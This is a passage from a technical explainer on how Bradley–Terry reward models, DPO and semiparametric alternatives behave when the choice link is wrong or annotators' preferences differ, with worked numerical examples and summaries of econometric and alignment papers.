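
Suppose each option has its own free score and the data are unlimited. As before, $P(i\succ j)$ is the true share of people who choose $i$ over $j$, and $\rho_{ij}$ is how often the data contain that pair. A small change in $r_i$ changes the Bradley–Terry loss at the rate

$$\sum_j \rho_{ij}\,\big[\sigma(r_i-r_j)-P(i\succ j)\big],$$

which must be zero for every option at the best fit. The left-hand terms add up to the wins that the model predicts for option $i$, and the right-hand terms to the wins it has in the data. The best fit therefore reproduces every option's win total. Halpern and colleagues trace this condition back to Zermelo, whose 1928 work was about rating chess players. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, give a converse that Bühlmann and Huber proved in 1963. If the win totals contain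 all the information that the data hold about the options' strengths, the model has to be Bradley–Terry.

Now suppose engineers draw both options in each pair independently from one distribution, in which option $j$ has probability $D_j$. Every option then faces the same mix of rivals, and the condition becomes

$$\sum_j D_j\,\sigma(r_i-r_j)=\sum_j D_j\,P(i\succ j).$$

The right side is the average win rate, the probability that option $i$ beats a randomly drawn rival. The left side is the same increasing function of $r_i$ for every option, so an option with a higher average win rate always gets a higher score. The Borda count, a voting rule, ranks candidates in the same way.

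In the invented example with three groups of people, option A won 60% of its comparisons with each rival. The fit still ranked B first when the engineers collected all three pairs equally often, because B had a higher average win rate. B won 40% of its comparisons with A and 90% of those with C, which averages to 65%, compared with 60% for A.

The same argument shows why a model with the wrong link often still gives the correct order. Suppose everyone has the same systematic utility $V$, and the true choice probability is $F(V_i-V_j)$ for some strictly increasing $F$ that isn't logistic. The average win rate of option $i$ is then $\sum_j D_j F(V_i-V_j)$, which rises with $V_i$. The fitted scores rise with the average win rate, so they rank the options by true utility.

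This guarantee holds only if the same curve applies to every pair, everyone shares one utility, and all options are compared with the same mix of other options, so unevenly chosen comparisons can invalidate it. Each option's score must also be able to vary independently of the others. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem by Ge and colleagues showing that, for some populations, a reward that is a weighted sum of fixed features ranks two responses in the opposite order to the one every annotator prefers.

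When people don't share one utility, the set of answers being compared can determine which one ranks first. Suppose engineers add two close paraphrases of A to the invented example, and people split evenly between A and its paraphrases. A's average win rate falls to 55%. B's falls further, to 52.5%, because it now loses to three versions of A, so A moves into first place. Halpern and colleagues consider this sensitivity to near-copies especially relevant for language models, which tend to produce many variants of the same answer. If everyone shared one utility and one increasing link, adding the paraphrases could change the distances between the scores but not their order.

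### What random answers do to distances

Suppose annotators answer at random 20% of the time, perhaps because they are tired or didn't read the responses, and otherwise follow the logistic curve exactly. Half of the random answers go to each response, so the true link is

$$F(d) = 0.1 + 0.8\,\sigma(d).$$

Consider two prompts with two responses each. On one prompt the true utility gap is 1, and on the other it is 4. People choose the better response 68.5% of the time on the first prompt and 88.6% on the second. A reward model with free scores matches these shares exactly, with score gaps of

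$$\log\frac{0.685}{0.315}\approx 0.78 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log\frac{0.886}{0.114}\approx 2.05 .$$

Restoring the first gap would require multiplying the scores by 1.29 and restoring the second would require 1.95, so no single rescaling corrects both. The distortion is worst for very large gaps. Raters pick the worse response 10% of the time even in the most obvious comparisons, so the fitted gap can never exceed $\log 9 \approx 2.20$, whether that response is somewhat worse or catastrophic.

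Some wrong links matter much less. Hamilton and colleagues note that logit and probit fits are usually very similar. If the true errors are normal, the utility gap on the logistic scale is 1.60 times the gap on the normal scale at a 60% majority and 1.98 times at a 99% majority. This conversion factor varies by about a quarter over that range, whereas with 20% random answers it varies by half just between the two prompts above. Swapping one bell-shaped error distribution for another is therefore a poor test of whether the link matters, since errors that remain likely however large the gap do more damage.

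One repair is to include the random answers in the model. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that Christiano and colleagues assumed a fixed 10% of uniformly random answers in their 2017 work on learning rewards from human preferences, but didn't explain how they chose the figure. The 2022 paper also considers estimating the share from the data. In the example, a model that assumes the correct share, 20%, recovers both gaps. A model that assumes 10% gives 0.87 and 2.56, which is better than the plain logistic fit but still too compressed. This repair works only if the analyst has guessed the type of error correctly.

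Even if annotators follow the logistic curve, data preparation can destroy the information about how far apart the options' utilities are. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems keep only the majority's choice for each pair and discard the size of the majority. If everyone shares one utility, a 51% majority and a 99% majority then look identical, and the better option in each pair always wins. According to Hamilton and colleagues, Bradley–Terry scores are finite only if, however one splits the options into two groups, each group wins at least once against the other. Majority labels from a shared utility violate this condition, so the loss keeps falling as the score gaps grow without limit. In practice, the gaps then depend on when training stops and on whatever else limits the scores.

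Engineers can also make the logistic curve correct by construction. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* proves that the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly if the winning and losing responses to a prompt come from two independent sources. For example, a strong model might write all the winners and a weak model all the losers. The fitted score of a response is then the logarithm of the ratio of the strong model's probability of writing it to the weak model's. The link is correct, but the score measures what distinguishes the two models, which need not be what people value.

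### From distances to the policy

If a system always returned its highest-reward response, distorted distances between rewards wouldn't matter as long as the order was right. They do matter for the policy that maximizes reward minus a KL penalty, because it multiplies each response's base probability by $e^{\beta r}$.

Suppose the base policy gives both responses to each prompt equal probability. The table shows how often the optimized policy then produces the better response.

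| Scores used | $\beta$ | True gap of 1 | True gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True utilities | 1 | 73% | 98% |
| Fitted scores | 1 | 68% | 89% |
| Fitted scores | 1.29 | 73% | 93% |
| Fitted scores | 1.95 | 82% | 98% |

With $\beta = 1$ and fitted scores, the policy reproduces the annotators' choice shares, including their random answers. On the prompt with the large gap, it gives the worse response 11% of the time instead of 2%. Raising $\beta$ can correct the behavior on either prompt, but not on both at once.

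This doesn't always do much harm. Suppose the engineers raise $\beta$ until the policy's average drift from the base policy over the two prompts matches that of the policy based on true utilities. That takes a $\beta$ of about 1.64, and the better response then appears 78% of the time on one prompt and 97% on the other. The policy has moved too far on the prompt where little was at stake and not far enough on the other, but it still achieves more than 99% of the possible gain in average true utility.

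Misspecification matters more when one of the responses is dangerous. On another prompt with a true gap of 10, the policy based on true utilities would produce the worse response about once in 22,000 answers. With the fitted scores and a $\beta$ of 1.64, it would do so about once in 38. The annotators' random answers limit how large the fitted gap can get, so training discourages a dangerous response hardly more than a poor one.

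### How economists leave the link free

Economists worried about getting the link wrong well before anyone trained a reward model. They usually kept the assumption that utility is a weighted sum of attributes, and asked what they could learn about the weights $b$ without knowing the distribution of the errors.

Charles Manski's maximum score estimator of 1975 chooses the weights that correctly predict the largest number of choices. For comparison $n$, let $x_n$ be the difference between the two options' attributes, and let $z_n$ be 1 if the person chose the first option and 0 otherwise. Up to the treatment of ties, the criterion in *Maximum score and non-smooth M-estimators with multiway dependence* (2026) amounts to maximizing

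$$\sum_n \Big[z_n\,\mathbb 1\{b\cdot x_n\ge 0\}+(1-z_n)\,\mathbb 1\{b\cdot x_n<0\}\Big],$$

where $\mathbb 1$ equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. The estimator requires only that the error have a median of zero whatever the attributes are. In other words, the option with the higher systematic utility must win more than half the time. The annotators who answer at random 20% of the time meet this condition, as would annotators whose error rate varied from pair to pair.

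Counting correct predictions can reveal distances in utility. Suppose most travelers take the faster train when saving an hour costs less than £12 and the slower one when it costs more. At £12 the two trains have equal systematic utility, which fixes the weight on time relative to the weight on money, whatever the noise distribution. The utility formula then gives all the other distances. *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (2018) notes that the weights are known only up to a common scale, and its conditions include at least one attribute that varies continuously, as the fare does here.

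The drawback of the maximum score estimator is slow learning. Kim and Pollard proved in 1990 that its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of choices, a result that *Two-Stage Maximum Score Estimator* (2020) builds on. Halving the error takes eight times as many choices, compared with four times for most estimators. The criterion is a step function, so a choice affects the estimate only if a small change in the weights would reverse the prediction for that choice. Joel Horowitz smoothed the steps in 1992, which speeds up learning if the noise distribution is also smooth.

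Other econometricians assumed more about the noise to learn more from each choice. Their estimators require the noise to have the same distribution for every pair, so that a single unknown curve converts utility gaps into choice probabilities. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) reviews these estimators and then adapts them to language models.

| Estimator | What the analyst maximizes | Assumption about the noise |
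|---|---|---|
| Maximum score (Manski 1975) | Number of choices predicted correctly | The better option wins more than half the time |
| Profiled link (Cosslett 1983) | Likelihood, over the weights and every non-decreasing link | Same distribution for every pair |
| Plug-in link (Klein and Spady 1993) | Likelihood, with a link estimated separately for each set of weights | Same distribution for every pair |
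| Maximum rank correlation (Han 1987) | How often a chosen option has a larger predicted advantage than an unchosen one | Same distribution for every pair |

Stephen Cosslett's method takes a set of candidate weights, finds the non-decreasing curve that makes the choices most probable under those weights, and records the likelihood. It then searches for the weights with the highest likelihood. The curve is easy to find. Suppose the analyst sorts the comparisons by predicted utility gap into four groups of equal size, and the first option wins 55%, 70%, 64% and 80% of the time. Because the curve cannot fall from 70% to 64%, the algorithm merges the two middle groups and assigns both 67%.

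Roger Klein and Richard Spady estimate the curve by a smooth regression of choices on predicted gaps. The estimated curve needn't be increasing when the candidate weights are wrong. Their estimator reaches the lower limit on variance that Cosslett derived for this problem. Aaron Han's estimator doesn't need the curve. It relies on the fact that, under one increasing link, the first option should win more often when its utility advantage over the second is larger. Its error shrinks with the square root of the number of choices, though its variance is generally larger than that of Klein and Spady's estimator.

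These methods assume much less about the link than logit does, but they rely on a simple utility formula, which a reward model doesn't have. Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, tries estimating the link from the data when every option has its own score, mostly for sports. The method fits Bradley–Terry scores, then fits the best non-decreasing link to those scores, and can repeat both steps.

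When the true link in simulations was a heavy-tailed Cauchy curve, Yamasaki's method predicted new results better than Bradley–Terry in many cases and ranked players slightly better in most. With 25 matches per observed pair, a standard rank correlation rose by about 0.01, to roughly 0.80. A single update of the link was best in most cases, and too many updates made predictions worse because the model began to fit noise. The method also improved most rankings for English football, American baseball and professional tennis. Yamasaki notes that when data were scarce, much of the benefit came from making extreme Bradley–Terry scores less extreme, which is unrelated to the link being wrong.

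### Semiparametric Preference Optimization

Kallus frees the link and allows a flexible reward at the same time, by aiming directly at the policy. Like DPO, the method starts by expressing the reward in terms of the optimal policy:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{1}{\beta}\,h(x,y)+c(x),\qquad h(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)},$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for all responses to a prompt. If people choose $y_1$ over $y_0$ with probability $F\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_0)\big)$, the constant cancels, and the probability becomes

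$$\Psi(t),\qquad t=h(x,y_1)-h(x,y_0),\qquad \Psi(t)=F(t/\beta).$$

DPO takes $F$ to be logistic, whereas Kallus lets $\Psi$ be any increasing curve that runs from 0 to 1. Because $\Psi$ is unknown, it can absorb the unknown $\beta$. Econometricians call the result a single-index model, because the prompt and both responses affect the choice only through one number, the index $t$. Engineers set the strength of optimization afterwards by rescaling the learned index until the policy's average divergence from the base policy reaches a fixed budget.

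Pairwise choices among three or more responses to a prompt can separate the shape of the curve from the utility gaps, because the gaps have to add up. Without that constraint, stretching all the large gaps and bending the curve to compensate would leave every probability unchanged. Suppose people choose A over B and B over C, each 68.5% of the time. One curve applies to both pairs, so the two gaps are equal, and the gap between A and C must be twice as large. If people choose A over C 80.5% of the time, then an 80.5% majority corresponds to twice the gap of a 68.5% majority. Kallus proves that when the data contain enough such triples, this additivity rules out every distortion except a common rescaling, which the divergence budget accounts for.

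Those percentages come from the annotators who answer at random 20% of the time. A logistic curve fitted to the first two pairs would predict that A beats C 82.5% of the time, only two points more than the true share. It would take about 1,500 comparisons of A and C to tell the two figures apart with reasonable confidence. The error is much easier to detect when the utility gaps are larger. If the true gap is 4 between A and B and also between B and C, the logistic fit predicts that A beats C 98% of the time, while the true figure is 90%.

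*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* develops three ways to train a policy, based on the estimators of Cosslett, Klein and Spady, and Han:

- Profiled SPO (PSPO) alternates between fitting the best non-decreasing curve to the current index and adjusting the policy. Kallus proves that it converges to the optimal policy with enough data but gives no rate, and warns that the objective can be rough and hard to optimize.
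- Orthogonalized SPO (OSPO) estimates the curve by smooth regression. Small errors in the estimated curve have only a second-order effect on the policy. The objective is the same for an index and its negative, so the engineers must check that the learned index correlates positively with people's choices. Otherwise they might train the policy to produce the worst responses.
- Ranking SPO (RSPO) compares comparisons with one another. Write $s$ for the gap that the policy implies in favor of the chosen response. DPO pushes each $s$ upward separately, whereas the practical version of RSPO takes two comparisons $i$ and $j$ and pushes $s_i+s_j$ upward. That version uses a logistic loss because gradient methods can't optimize a step function, so the theorem about exact ranking doesn't cover it directly.

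For one class of flexible policies, OSPO's error bound shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$ and RSPO's like $n^{-1/12}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons and logarithmic factors are ignored. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many comparisons for OSPO and 4,096 times as many for RSPO. These are upper bounds, so actual performance may be much better.

The proofs also require the engineers' class of policies to contain the optimal one. This is a strong requirement if, as Gopalan and colleagues argue, a language model can't express most true rewards. If the class doesn't contain the optimal policy, Kallus expects each method to converge to its own pseudo-true policy, but leaves the analysis to future work. The data must also include the kinds of pairs that the base policy would produce, which is automatic if the engineers draw both responses from that policy. Dropping the assumption of a known link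 therefore doesn't remove the errors that come from a limited policy class or missing comparisons.

### Two experiments with simulated choices

Kallus first tested the methods on an artificial problem with ten possible actions and a context of 20 random numbers. A randomly chosen neural network determined the true reward. The simulated choices followed the link

$$F(u)=\tfrac12\,\sigma\big(4(u-s)\big)+\tfrac12\,\sigma\big(4(u+s)\big),$$

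which is logistic when the shift $s$ is 0. One way to picture it is that half of the answers come from people with a bias of size $s$ toward the first response they see, and half from people with an equal bias toward the second.

At a shift of 1.5, the largest in the experiment, a true gap of 0.5 produces a 51% majority, a gap of 1.5 produces 75%, and a gap of 3 produces 99.9%. A logistic fit would estimate these gaps as about 0.04, 1.1 and 6.7. This link shrinks small gaps almost to nothing and exaggerates large ones, whereas random answers compress large gaps.

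Each run used 1,000 simulated pairs, and Kallus repeated the experiment 1,000 times. When the link was logistic, all the methods did well. As the shift grew, the DPO policy's average reward fell at the same divergence budget. RSPO did well under small shifts but also declined as the shift grew, which Kallus attributes to its logistic loss. PSPO did less well overall, but its performance hardly changed with the shift. OSPO did best at every shift, including zero, so working without a known link did not visibly reduce its performance in this setting.

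The other experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, after light training on example responses from the UltraFeedback dataset. The model generated two responses to each of 5,000 UltraFeedback prompts. An existing reward model scored them, and Kallus treated the scores as the true reward. He then generated the choices using a shifted link of the same family, without the factor of 4. As in the artificial problem, the methods performed similarly under a logistic link, and DPO performed worse relative to the other methods as the shift grew. But the ranking of the new methods changed. PSPO and OSPO were noisy, while RSPO, the new method most similar to DPO, was the most stable.

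This is thin evidence about language models. The experiment had four replications, and Kallus advises reading the results only qualitatively. By default, a run made 100 steps with four comparisons each, so it used at most 400 of the 5,000. Kallus also mixed 5% of a logistic curve into the links of PSPO and OSPO to keep training stable. The experiment shows that these methods can run on a language model, but not which of them would work best at full scale.

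In simulations, the true reward is known, so the experimenter can vary the link alone and measure how much reward each policy loses. But simulations can't show whether people's choices depart from the logistic curve as far as the simulated ones do, or in the same direction. If real annotators are close to logistic, the added complexity of a nonparametric method brings little benefit. With real annotators, there is also no true reward to check against. Measuring how often a reward model predicts new choices correctly wouldn't settle the matter, because that accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, not on how much higher it scores.

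### One curve for every pair

Kallus's methods require that the noise not depend on which pair of responses the annotator sees. The simulated choices also satisfy this assumption by construction, because one curve converts utility gaps into probabilities for every pair. Real noise may well depend on the pair. Long responses are probably harder to compare than short ones, and poems harder than arithmetic.

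If people's comparisons of poems are noisier than their comparisons of solutions, the learned score gaps between poems will be too small, even if the link is estimated from the data. With a true gap of 1 on both kinds of prompt and twice as much noise for poems, people choose the better solution 73% of the time and the better poem 62% of the time. Any method that fits one curve to both must treat the poems as closer in quality. The additivity argument doesn't help, because it assumes that equal majorities mean equal gaps, which is false when the noise differs between prompts.

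Noise that varies within a prompt can even reverse the order. Let A, B and C have true utilities of 1.7, 1.5 and 0, and suppose A is a long essay that doubles the noise in every comparison it takes part in. The choices are then as follows:

| Pair | Share choosing the better response |
|---|---|
| A over B | 52.5% |
| A over C | 70.1% |
| B over C | 81.8% |

A has the highest utility, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. But A's average win rate is 61% and B's is 65%, so a Bradley–Terry fit with all pairs equally common ranks B first. No other increasing link could fit these shares either. Because a majority prefers A to B, A's score would have to be above B's. A would then have to beat C at least as often as B does, but it beats C less often.

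Maximum score still works in this example because the better response wins a majority in every pair, but with a flexible reward it can recover only the order. Any scores that put A above B and B above C predict the same winners, but they lead to different policies after optimization. Kallus likewise notes that knowing only the median of the noise lets one recover little more than the sign of each gap, unless the utility formula is about as simple as a weighted sum. Econometricians can accept such weak assumptions about noise because their formula supplies the distances. Engineers who give up the formula need either one curve for all pairs or information about distances from a source other than the choices. Some methods avoid the reward model altogether, as *Sign-SZPO* (2025) does for an unknown link.

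## When people want different things

A reward model gives every annotator the same utility function. If their scores differ, a single model fitted to the pooled answers can be wrong even when each annotator follows a Bradley–Terry model exactly, so that the utility formula and the link are right for every individual.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with two equally large groups and three responses. These are the true rewards:

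| Response | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The logistic curve turns these rewards into choice probabilities for each group, and the pooled data show the average of the two:

| Choice | Group A | Group B | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 over 1 | 0.7% | 99.8% | 50.2% |
| 2 over 3 | 4.7% | 99.3% | 52.0% |
| 1 over 3 | 88.1% | 26.9% | 57.5% |

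No Bradley–Terry model can produce the pooled column. The model requires log-odds to add across comparisons, so the first two rows would imply that 51.8% of people prefer response 1 to response 3, but the true share is 57.5%.

Pooling also loses most of the information about how much people care, because the logistic curve is nearly flat for large gaps. Group B prefers response 2 to response 1 by 6 points. If group B valued response 2 by another 6 points, the average reward of response 2 would rise by 3, but its pooled share against response 1 would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points.

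When people's utility gaps $d$ differ only moderately, the pooled share is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(d)]\;\approx\;\sigma(\bar d)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar d)\,\mathrm{Var}(d),$$

where $\bar d$ is the average gap. The second derivative $\sigma''$ is negative when $\bar d$ is positive, so disagreement pulls the majority toward even odds and shrinks the fitted score gap.

### Two percent or four percent

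The fit ranks responses by average win rate, as the previous section showed, so the ranking depends on which responses each one is compared with. In the example, response 1 does better against response 3 than response 2 does, so the ranking favors response 1 more as engineers draw response 3 more often. The table counts a response drawn against itself as a tie and assumes that engineers draw responses 1 and 2 equally often.

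| How often engineers draw response 3 | Win rate of response 1 | Win rate of response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50.05% | 50.14% |
| 4% | 50.20% | 50.18% |
| 33% | 52.43% | 50.75% |

Response 2 ranks first at 2%, in line with the average rewards, but response 1 ranks first at 4%, even though nobody's preferences have changed and the data are unlimited.

The win rates at 2% and 4% are so close that this switch alone would hardly affect a policy trained with a KL penalty. The compression of the scores matters more. If engineers draw all three responses equally often, the fitted scores lie within about 0.22 of one another, while the true averages span a full point. With equal starting probabilities and $\beta = 1$, a policy optimized for the true averages would produce response 2 with probability 51%. A policy optimized for the fitted scores would produce it with probability 34%, and response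 1 with probability 37%.

More careful annotators don't necessarily help. Shirali and colleagues point out that doubling everyone's noise in this example, with equal draws, puts response 2 back in first place, at about 52% to 51%. Noise shrinks the gaps in utility relative to the errors, and the logistic curve is closer to a straight line over small gaps, so the pooled shares reflect the average utilities better.

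### Disagreement from other sources

Different tastes are one case of a more general problem. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, the day of the week, or the annotator's instructions. For example, one widely used dataset from Anthropic combines comparisons of helpfulness with comparisons of harmlessness, and the input to a reward model trained on both doesn't include which instruction applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned scores rank options by average win rate whatever the hidden context is, provided that annotators compare all pairs equally often and every score can vary freely.

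Their motivating example is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Training on their comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This slightly improves the answers for most users but badly harms the students who need the grant to afford college.

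If people could report their utilities as numbers, ordinary least-squares regression would avoid this, because it converges to their average over the hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that annotators can have an incentive to misreport their preferences. Someone who wants response 1 to win might vote against its closest rival even when the rival is the better response in the pair.

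### Electric cars in a Pew survey

Invented rewards can make a rare problem look common, so Shirali and colleagues looked for the problem in Pew Research Center surveys. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four answers from "very likely" (A) to "not at all likely" (D). The researchers divided the respondents into Republicans (45%), Democrats (48%) and people with no stated leaning (7%), then estimated each group's reward for each answer from how often the group chose it.

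When all four answers were drawn equally often, answer C had the highest average win rate, although every group ranked it second or third. D had the highest average reward, and was the first choice of Republicans and the second choice of people with no stated leaning. Moving 20 percentage points of sampling probability between answers (a total variation distance of 0.2) was enough to remove C from first place.

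Some change to the sampling distribution could alter the win-rate ranking for 306 (20%) of 1,519 questions from 19 surveys. The top answer changed in 136 of these. For half of the 306, a shift of less than 23 percentage points was enough to change the ranking.

These figures show that the problem can arise with ordinary preferences, but they are weak evidence about how often it affects reward models. The survey respondents didn't compare pairs of answers, so the researchers calculated the pairwise choices from a logit model of each group. The answers also describe the respondents' own plans, so a high "reward" for D doesn't mean that Republicans want everyone else to give that answer. In the other 80% of questions, the ranking was the same under every sampling distribution that included all the answers.

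### Why more anonymous choices don't help

Another example from Shirali and colleagues shows why it is difficult to recover average utility from the same data, even with a better method. Everyone gives a plain response a reward of 0.5. For a provocative alternative, 90% of people have a reward of 1, and the other 10%, who find it offensive, have a reward of −10. The average reward is 0.5 for the plain response and −0.1 for the provocative one. But 56% of choices favor the provocative response, because each choice counts equally, however strongly the person feels.

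If everybody in another population prefers the provocative response by 0.24, 56% of choices again favor it. The average utility gap is +0.24 in this population and −0.60 in the earlier population, so the better response differs. But an engineer who sees one anonymous choice per person gets the same data from both.

Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably rank responses by average utility from anonymous comparisons if there are at least two responses and at least two types of people. This holds for any continuous link. One of their proofs takes any population, multiplies everyone's rewards by a large number $\gamma$, and adds indifferent people until the original population makes up only a fraction $1/\gamma$ of the total. The average rewards stay the same, but nearly everyone is now indifferent, so the choices look like coin flips. Since this works for every possible ranking,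 no method can guarantee to beat random guessing by a fixed margin with a sample size that depends only on the average rewards.

The proof only works if utilities can grow without limit. If they can't, choices do reveal something about average utility, and one can ask how much a method might lose.

### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this loss with a quantity called distortion. They divide the highest average utility that any policy could achieve by the average utility of the policy that the method produces with unlimited data. The method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all possible populations, so a distortion of 1 would be perfect.

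They assume that all utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person follows a personal Bradley–Terry model. The precision $\mu$, which is higher when people choose less noisily, is the same for everyone. If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\mu}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\mu}}{1-e^{-\mu}} .$$

This is the slope of the logistic curve at zero divided by its average slope between zero and the largest possible gap. It would equal 1 if the curve were straight. Without a KL penalty, RLHF picks the response with the highest average win rate, and its distortion is at most the square of this ratio.

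| Precision $\mu$ | Share choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lower bound for every method | Upper bound for the highest average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

For large $\mu$, choosing the option with the highest average win rate has a worst case of at least about $\mu$, roughly twice the lower bound for every method. Gölz and colleagues show that the worst case for Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy to do well in comparisons with every rival policy, matches that lower bound exactly.

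The lower bound comes from a population in which every pair of responses splits evenly. A minority assigns a utility of 1 to one special response and 0 to the rest. The majority assigns 0 to the special response and the same small utility to each of the others. With $\mu = 5$ and a majority utility of 0.01, every pair splits evenly when the minority is 2.5% of the population. The special response then has an average utility of 0.025, compared with 0.010 for the others, but the data can't distinguish it from them.

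A ratio can make a small loss look large. The loss in that case is 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the majority's utility is 0.3 and the minority is 39% of the population, the ratio is still 2.1, but the loss is 0.21. The ratio also depends on where zero lies, which we can't infer from people's choices.

When the policy must stay close to the base policy, RLHF can do much worse. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion can grow exponentially with $\mu$, and a small numerical version of their construction shows how. Suppose $\mu = 5$ and there are three responses, X, Y and Z, with utilities of 0.2, 0 and 1 for 97% of people and 0, 1 and 0 for the other 3%. X has an average utility of 0.194 and Y only 0.03, and 71% of people would choose X over Y.

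Suppose, however, that 99% of the responses engineers draw for comparison are Z. Y beats Z 3.6% of the time and X beats Z 3.2%, so the reward model ranks Y above X. This ranking matters if the base policy almost never produces Z, the best response, because the KL limit then keeps the new policy from producing Z often. Training can mostly only shift probability between X and Y, and it shifts it toward Y. Nash learning keeps its guarantee here because it compares policies that stay equally close to the base policy.

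This failure requires the comparison data to differ greatly from what the base policy produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether RLHF's distortion can still grow exponentially when engineers draw the comparisons from the base policy. All these bounds describe the least favorable population, and distortion may be much lower in real populations.

### In defense of the average win rate

The discussion so far treats average utility as the goal and average win rate as a distorted measure of it. One can also defend average win rate as a fair way to settle disagreements. Halpern and colleagues explain that it rewards broad acceptability. A response can rank high because most people find it better than most alternatives, even if it is no group's favorite, and a response that divides people tends to rank lower.

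Shirali and colleagues use an example to argue against the win rate, but it also shows the win rate's appeal. One third of people value long summaries at 4 and short ones at 0, another third value short ones at 4 and long ones at 0, and the remaining third value both at 0. Everybody values a medium-length summary at 1. The average reward is 1.33 for long and short summaries and 1 for medium ones, but the medium summary has the highest win rate. An engineer who can offer only one length could reasonably choose the medium one, since either alternative gives two thirds of people nothing. Halpern and colleagues also report the opposing complaint that such a rule favors bland responses over distinctive ones.

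Average utility is a contestable goal. It ranks a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 equal to one that gives half of the people 3 and the other half 1, although a more egalitarian goal would favor the first. It also requires comparing the strength of different people's preferences. A Bradley–Terry model assigns larger utility gaps to people who choose more consistently, so averaging gives them more influence, and it isn't obvious that they should have it.

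Shirali and colleagues give a technical argument for averaging people's rewards. Adding a constant to all of one person's rewards leaves that person's choices unchanged, so it shouldn't change the group's ranking either. Under mild conditions, only weighted sums of people's rewards satisfy this, and equal weights are the natural choice. The argument rules out maximizing the reward of the worst-off person, unless someone first decides what counts as zero for each person. It doesn't settle how to compare the scales of different people's rewards. Shirali and colleagues call the choice of aggregation a social and policy question, and say policymakers might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

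The defense of the average win rate is weakest when it comes to how responses are sampled. A voting rule needs a fixed list of candidates, and in reward learning the candidates are whichever responses the engineers happened to sample, so anyone who defends the average win rate must also defend that pool of responses. In the example of the provocative response, there is no compromise to find, so the rule lets a nearly indifferent majority choose a response that offends everyone else.

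### Asking the same person more than once

The impossibility result applies to anonymous single choices, so the obvious remedy is to ask each person several questions and record who gave which answers. Suppose everyone compares the plain and provocative responses twice, with independent noise each time. If everyone prefers the provocative response by 0.24, 31% choose it both times. If 90% slightly prefer it and 10% find it offensive, 35% choose it both times, so the two populations no longer produce the same data.

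Mixed logit uses this information by treating a person's answers as a set. If $\alpha$ stands for a person's weights on the features and $z_t$ is the difference in features between the chosen and the rejected option in question $t$, the likelihood of that person's answers is

$$\int \prod_{t}\sigma(\alpha\cdot z_t)\,dG(\alpha).$$

The product is inside the integral because each annotator's weights stay the same from one question to the next. According to Halpern and colleagues, Chidambaram and colleagues show that two comparisons per annotator can identify the whole distribution of types if utility is a weighted sum of features and mild structural conditions hold. With that distribution, engineers could choose between average utility and a more egalitarian goal.

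This is hard in practice even with two answers. A person who prefers the plain response by 10.5 chooses the provocative one about once in 36,000 times, and someone who prefers it by 5 does so about once in 150 times. A few answers about the same pair can't tell these people apart, although the difference between them has a large effect on the average. Comparisons with other bad responses could tell them apart if the utility formula relates the responses correctly. The assumed distribution of tastes also matters, as Torres and colleagues showed in simulations for sensitivity to cost.

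Shirali and colleagues propose a simpler correction to DPO that doesn't model every person. It requires two labels from the same annotator, who can stay anonymous otherwise. From many such pairs, a model learns the probability $J_1$ that a random person would choose a given response twice, and the probability $J_2$ that the person would choose it once and then reject it. These give the variance of people's utility gaps, approximately

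$$\mathrm{Var}(d)\approx\frac{J_1-(J_1+J_2)^2}{\sigma'(\bar d)^2}.$$

The method plugs this variance into the earlier approximation for pooled shares and fits the policy to the corrected probabilities. In a simulation with 40 possible responses arranged in a circle and three groups with different favorites, ordinary DPO favored the middle group's responses, while the best policy favored those on either side. The correction moved DPO toward the best policy.

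But the correction uses only the variance, so it can make the estimate worse when disagreement is lopsided. In the example of the provocative response, the ordinary fit gives a gap of +0.24. The corrected equation's nearest solution is +0.28, which is further from the true average of −0.60. The approximation treats disagreement as balanced around the average, but here a few people have an extreme preference in one direction.

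If engineers know the types and can get a label from each, they can recover the average exactly. With $k$ equally common types, whose utility gaps in favor of a response are $d_1,\dots,d_k$, the odds of a unanimous vote for it over a unanimous vote against it are

$$\prod_{u=1}^{k}\frac{\sigma(d_u)}{\sigma(-d_u)}=e^{d_1+\cdots+d_k}.$$

Choices in unanimous votes therefore follow a logistic curve in $k$ times the average gap, and training on these votes alone gives the right policy. But this discards most of the data when people disagree strongly. In the example with groups A and B, fewer than 1% of comparisons between responses 1 and 2 would be unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any direct method of this kind that converges to the right policy must ignore every split vote.

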